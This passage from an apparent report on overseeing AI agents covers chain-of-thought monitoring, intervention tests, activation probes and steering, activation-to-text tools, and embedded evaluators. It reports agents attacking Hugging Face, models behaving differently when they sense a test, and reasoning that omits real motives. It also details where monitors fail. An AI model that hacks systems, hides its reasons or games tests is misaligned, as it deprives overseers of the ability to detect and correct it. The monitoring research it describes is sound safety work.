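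*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts the failures by cause. For example, the agent that found two opening dates for a bridge might leave out of its reasoning why it chose one. It might give the reason in shorthand that neither people nor other models can follow. Or it might write plainly that it picked the first date to save time, and the monitor might still conclude that it had compared the sources. A better monitor would fix the last problem and perhaps the shorthand, but it couldn't recover a reason that the agent left out.

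### Testing whether the text gives the real reason

Researchers can't look up a model's real reason for an answer, so they introduce one themselves. In an intervention test, they change something in the model's input, check whether its behaviour changes, and ask a monitor to identify the cause. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI included this type of test in a suite they released in 2025. The suite also includes questions whose answers have a known property, and monitors are asked for evidence that the model used that property.

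*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) turns the intervention test into a score. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of its attempts at a problem without a hint and 80 per cent with one.

1. Half of the successes with the hint might have happened anyway, since 40 is half of 80. The hint must account for at least the other half. Call this minimum share R, which is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8, or 0.5.
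2. The monitor reads the successful attempts made with the hint and attributes a share F of them to it.
3. The score is F / R, with a maximum of 1.

If the monitor attributes 30 per cent of those successes to the hint, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Researchers can calculate the score for a monitor that sees only the reasoning, one that sees only the actions, and one that sees every message. The difference between the last two scores measures how much a monitor gains from seeing the reasoning and other messages as well as the actions.

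Under this formula, a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get the maximum score of 1, so researchers also need to count how often it cites a hint that wasn't there. An intervention test can measure only the causes that researchers thought to plant, and a planted hint is simpler than many real motives. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they believed in a scorer that didn't exist.

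Earlier research found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used Guan and colleagues' suite of monitorability tests to compare Gemma with DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, which refines many tokens together instead of writing them strictly one after another. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma in every test, yet the two models were about equally monitorable. In one dataset, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was no misbehavior for the monitors to detect.

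### Models that need to write less

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI also reported that the model could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

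Anthropic's finding is about what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability may still do so most of the time, but a monitor would then rely on the model's habits, because the task would no longer require written reasoning. OpenAI reported both an increase in this ability and a fall in what monitors could detect, which is more direct evidence that written reasoning, one of the best sources of information about motives, is getting worse.

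New model designs could speed up the shift from written reasoning to reasoning in internal activations. A looped model passes its data through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With 80 layers and four passes, it could take 320 successive steps instead of 80, so fewer tasks would require written reasoning. Other experimental models carry long reasoning forward as activations and may not need to write any of it down.

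The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models specifically to make their reasoning easier to monitor helped both those whose monitorability had degraded and those where it hadn't. The training also made the reasoning more faithful, meaning that the text better reflected how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues had warned that training the reasoning directly, for example to keep it short or inoffensive, could do the opposite. The results suggest that the effect depends on what the training rewards. The researchers have yet to establish whether the gains survive the further training that developers do to improve other abilities.

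Korbak and colleagues' position paper recommended that developers publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its results, which is consistent with the paper's recommendation to weigh monitorability against other risks and benefits.

### Classifiers that read activations

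As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. They contain information that the model may use without writing it down. The simplest tool for reading this information is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

To build a probe for deception, for example, researchers collect passages they have labelled honest or deceptive, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. The probe learns a weight for each number. For a list of activations *h*, it calculates

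p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1, 0.5, −2) and b is 0, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and p, the probe's estimate of the probability of deception, is about 0.62.

A probe needs little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. But it can detect only what its labelled training examples cover, and it may learn a feature that merely correlates with the label. If most of the deceptive examples are about money, the probe may detect financial topics instead of deception. Traffic classifiers that recognise familiar tasks or machines have the same weakness.

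Researchers can also change activations to see what they do. If a direction *v* in the activations corresponds to awareness of being tested, they can subtract some of it while the model runs:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic used this technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved in 0 per cent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. With some of its awareness of testing subtracted, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent.

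The original 0 per cent was therefore better evidence of the model's ability to recognise a test than of how it would behave elsewhere. The true rate could be higher than 8 per cent, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test. But changing activations can also have side effects, which might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Researchers can check for this by subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size and comparing the results.

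### Turning activations into text

Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a more open-ended tool at Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two copies of the model under study to translate activations into ordinary sentences.

1. The researchers record a list of activations *h* from the model.
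2. The first copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of *h*.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Call its attempt ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two lists, as small as possible.

The second copy is needed because nobody has a correct translation to compare with the first copy's description. If the second copy can recover the numbers from the description, the description must contain much of their information. But it could still be false or even unreadable, since the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers say their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful. The descriptions still became more informative during training in all three models they measured, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5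 and Opus 4.6.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning would have found no direct statement of that belief. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

A separate experiment offers a clearer test because the right answer was known. The researchers asked automated investigators to find out what was wrong with a model that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. Investigators with the translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would explain a real incident.

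The tool also raises a privacy problem. Its descriptions of the model's activations included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that could be inferred from the conversation. An auditor who wasn't trying to learn anything about the user might therefore learn their job, even if the user never mentioned it.

In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain neural networks completely, but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the concern that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

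According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute, the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that because a model computes with numbers, any account of that computation in words may leave something out or distort it. He concludes that neither written reasoning nor probes for concepts that people have named can ever be a completely sound safeguard, and he recommends controls that don't depend on understanding the model. One is taint tracking, which labels data that came from a model and enforces rules about which parts of a system that data may affect. Such a rule could protect a password file whatever the agent was thinking, but it wouldn't help an investigator find out why the agent tried to change the file.

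### Why nobody read the activations in July

Investigators usually have transcripts but no activations, because activations take up far more space. A hypothetical model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token would generate 2 megabytes of activations per token. For a transcript of a million tokens, the text takes up a few megabytes and the activations would take up 2 terabytes.

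Investigators can recompute activations later by running the exact text through the same model. A company that stores its agents' calls to an open-weight model could do this itself. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators couldn't do this because, according to OpenAI, even its own researchers had no access to the research model that had done most of the hacking.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the word "activation" doesn't appear in the investigators' 91 pages. Henry blames this partly on the tools, and quotes the Google DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including the behaviour of agents in complex environments with long reasoning. A probe or a translation tool might have helped settle whether the agents in the July attack were mainly seeking solutions or information about the scorer, but someone would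 first have had to show that it worked on transcripts this long.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it shows of actions | What it shows of motive | Who has access | Known errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | When data moves, how much, and usually where to | Almost nothing | Internet providers, network owners and others on the path | Classifiers confuse similar steps, and false alarms swamp rare cases | Nobody reads the words, but people may not know that anyone is watching |
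| Decrypted API calls | Exact tool calls and the results sent back | The user's stated purpose, which may be a lie | The provider, gateways, relays and companies that decrypt their own traffic | Reported results can be false, and attackers can split up their work | Prompts, files and passwords are readable |
| Written reasoning | Plans, including actions the agent considered but didn't take | Often a stated reason | The provider, users of services that display it, and anyone running an open-weight model | The text can omit the real reason or be hard to follow, and monitors can misread it | It can repeat private content and add guesses about the user |
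| Activations | Little, unless matched with a transcript | Possible unstated beliefs, such as awareness of a test | The provider and anyone running an open-weight model | Probes can learn the wrong pattern, and translations can be wrong | They can reveal traits the user never stated |

The four sources of evidence work best together. Activations might suggest that an agent suspected a test, but without the API calls an investigator wouldn't know what it did next. Only traffic can be collected without relying on the agent's own software or model provider, so investigators can use it to check the times and destinations in their records.

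Outsiders usually have only network traffic because the rest exists on machines they don't control. Encryption hides the contents of API calls. Providers often withhold raw reasoning because competitors can use it to train their own models, and servers normally discard activations once the model has used them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

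### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders received more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw reasoning. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to have evaluators work inside their companies.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want to work inside the company. Outside testers have often received only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly used a research model at a much earlier stage, so a test of the finished product couldn't have caught them. An evaluator outside the company also can't check whether its monitors cover every place it uses a model.

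Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. But it can require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

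OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Inside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Models at several stages of training, training data and monitoring records |
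| Goodfire | Training runs, for faults and signs of misalignment | The models' internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | Transcripts, monitoring records and models from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Raw reasoning, selected tests and earlier transcripts |

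Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Their answer could show how far OpenAI can rely on reading its models' written reasoning.

Goodfire is the only one of the four assigned mainly to read model internals, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings, so outsiders should get at least a partial view.

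Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that criticism by describing Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides on any request to see more. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

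The publication rules matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under those terms, Transluce couldn't have published findings about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would have received them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

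Even with better terms, these evaluators would mostly see how a company's models behave in training, testing and internal use. They don't appear to have a role in helping a firm that finds an unfamiliar agent on its own network. That firm would still have to rely on its traffic records, whatever it can collect from its own machines, and any help the provider chooses to give.

Inside access may be most useful for checking simple facts. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's claims about its monitors, starting with whether they run everywhere the developer uses its models. OpenAI had a monitor for written reasoning before July but wasn't running it on the ExploitGym tests. An evaluator could have discovered that by asking for a list of where the monitor was switched on, without reading any reasoning or activations.
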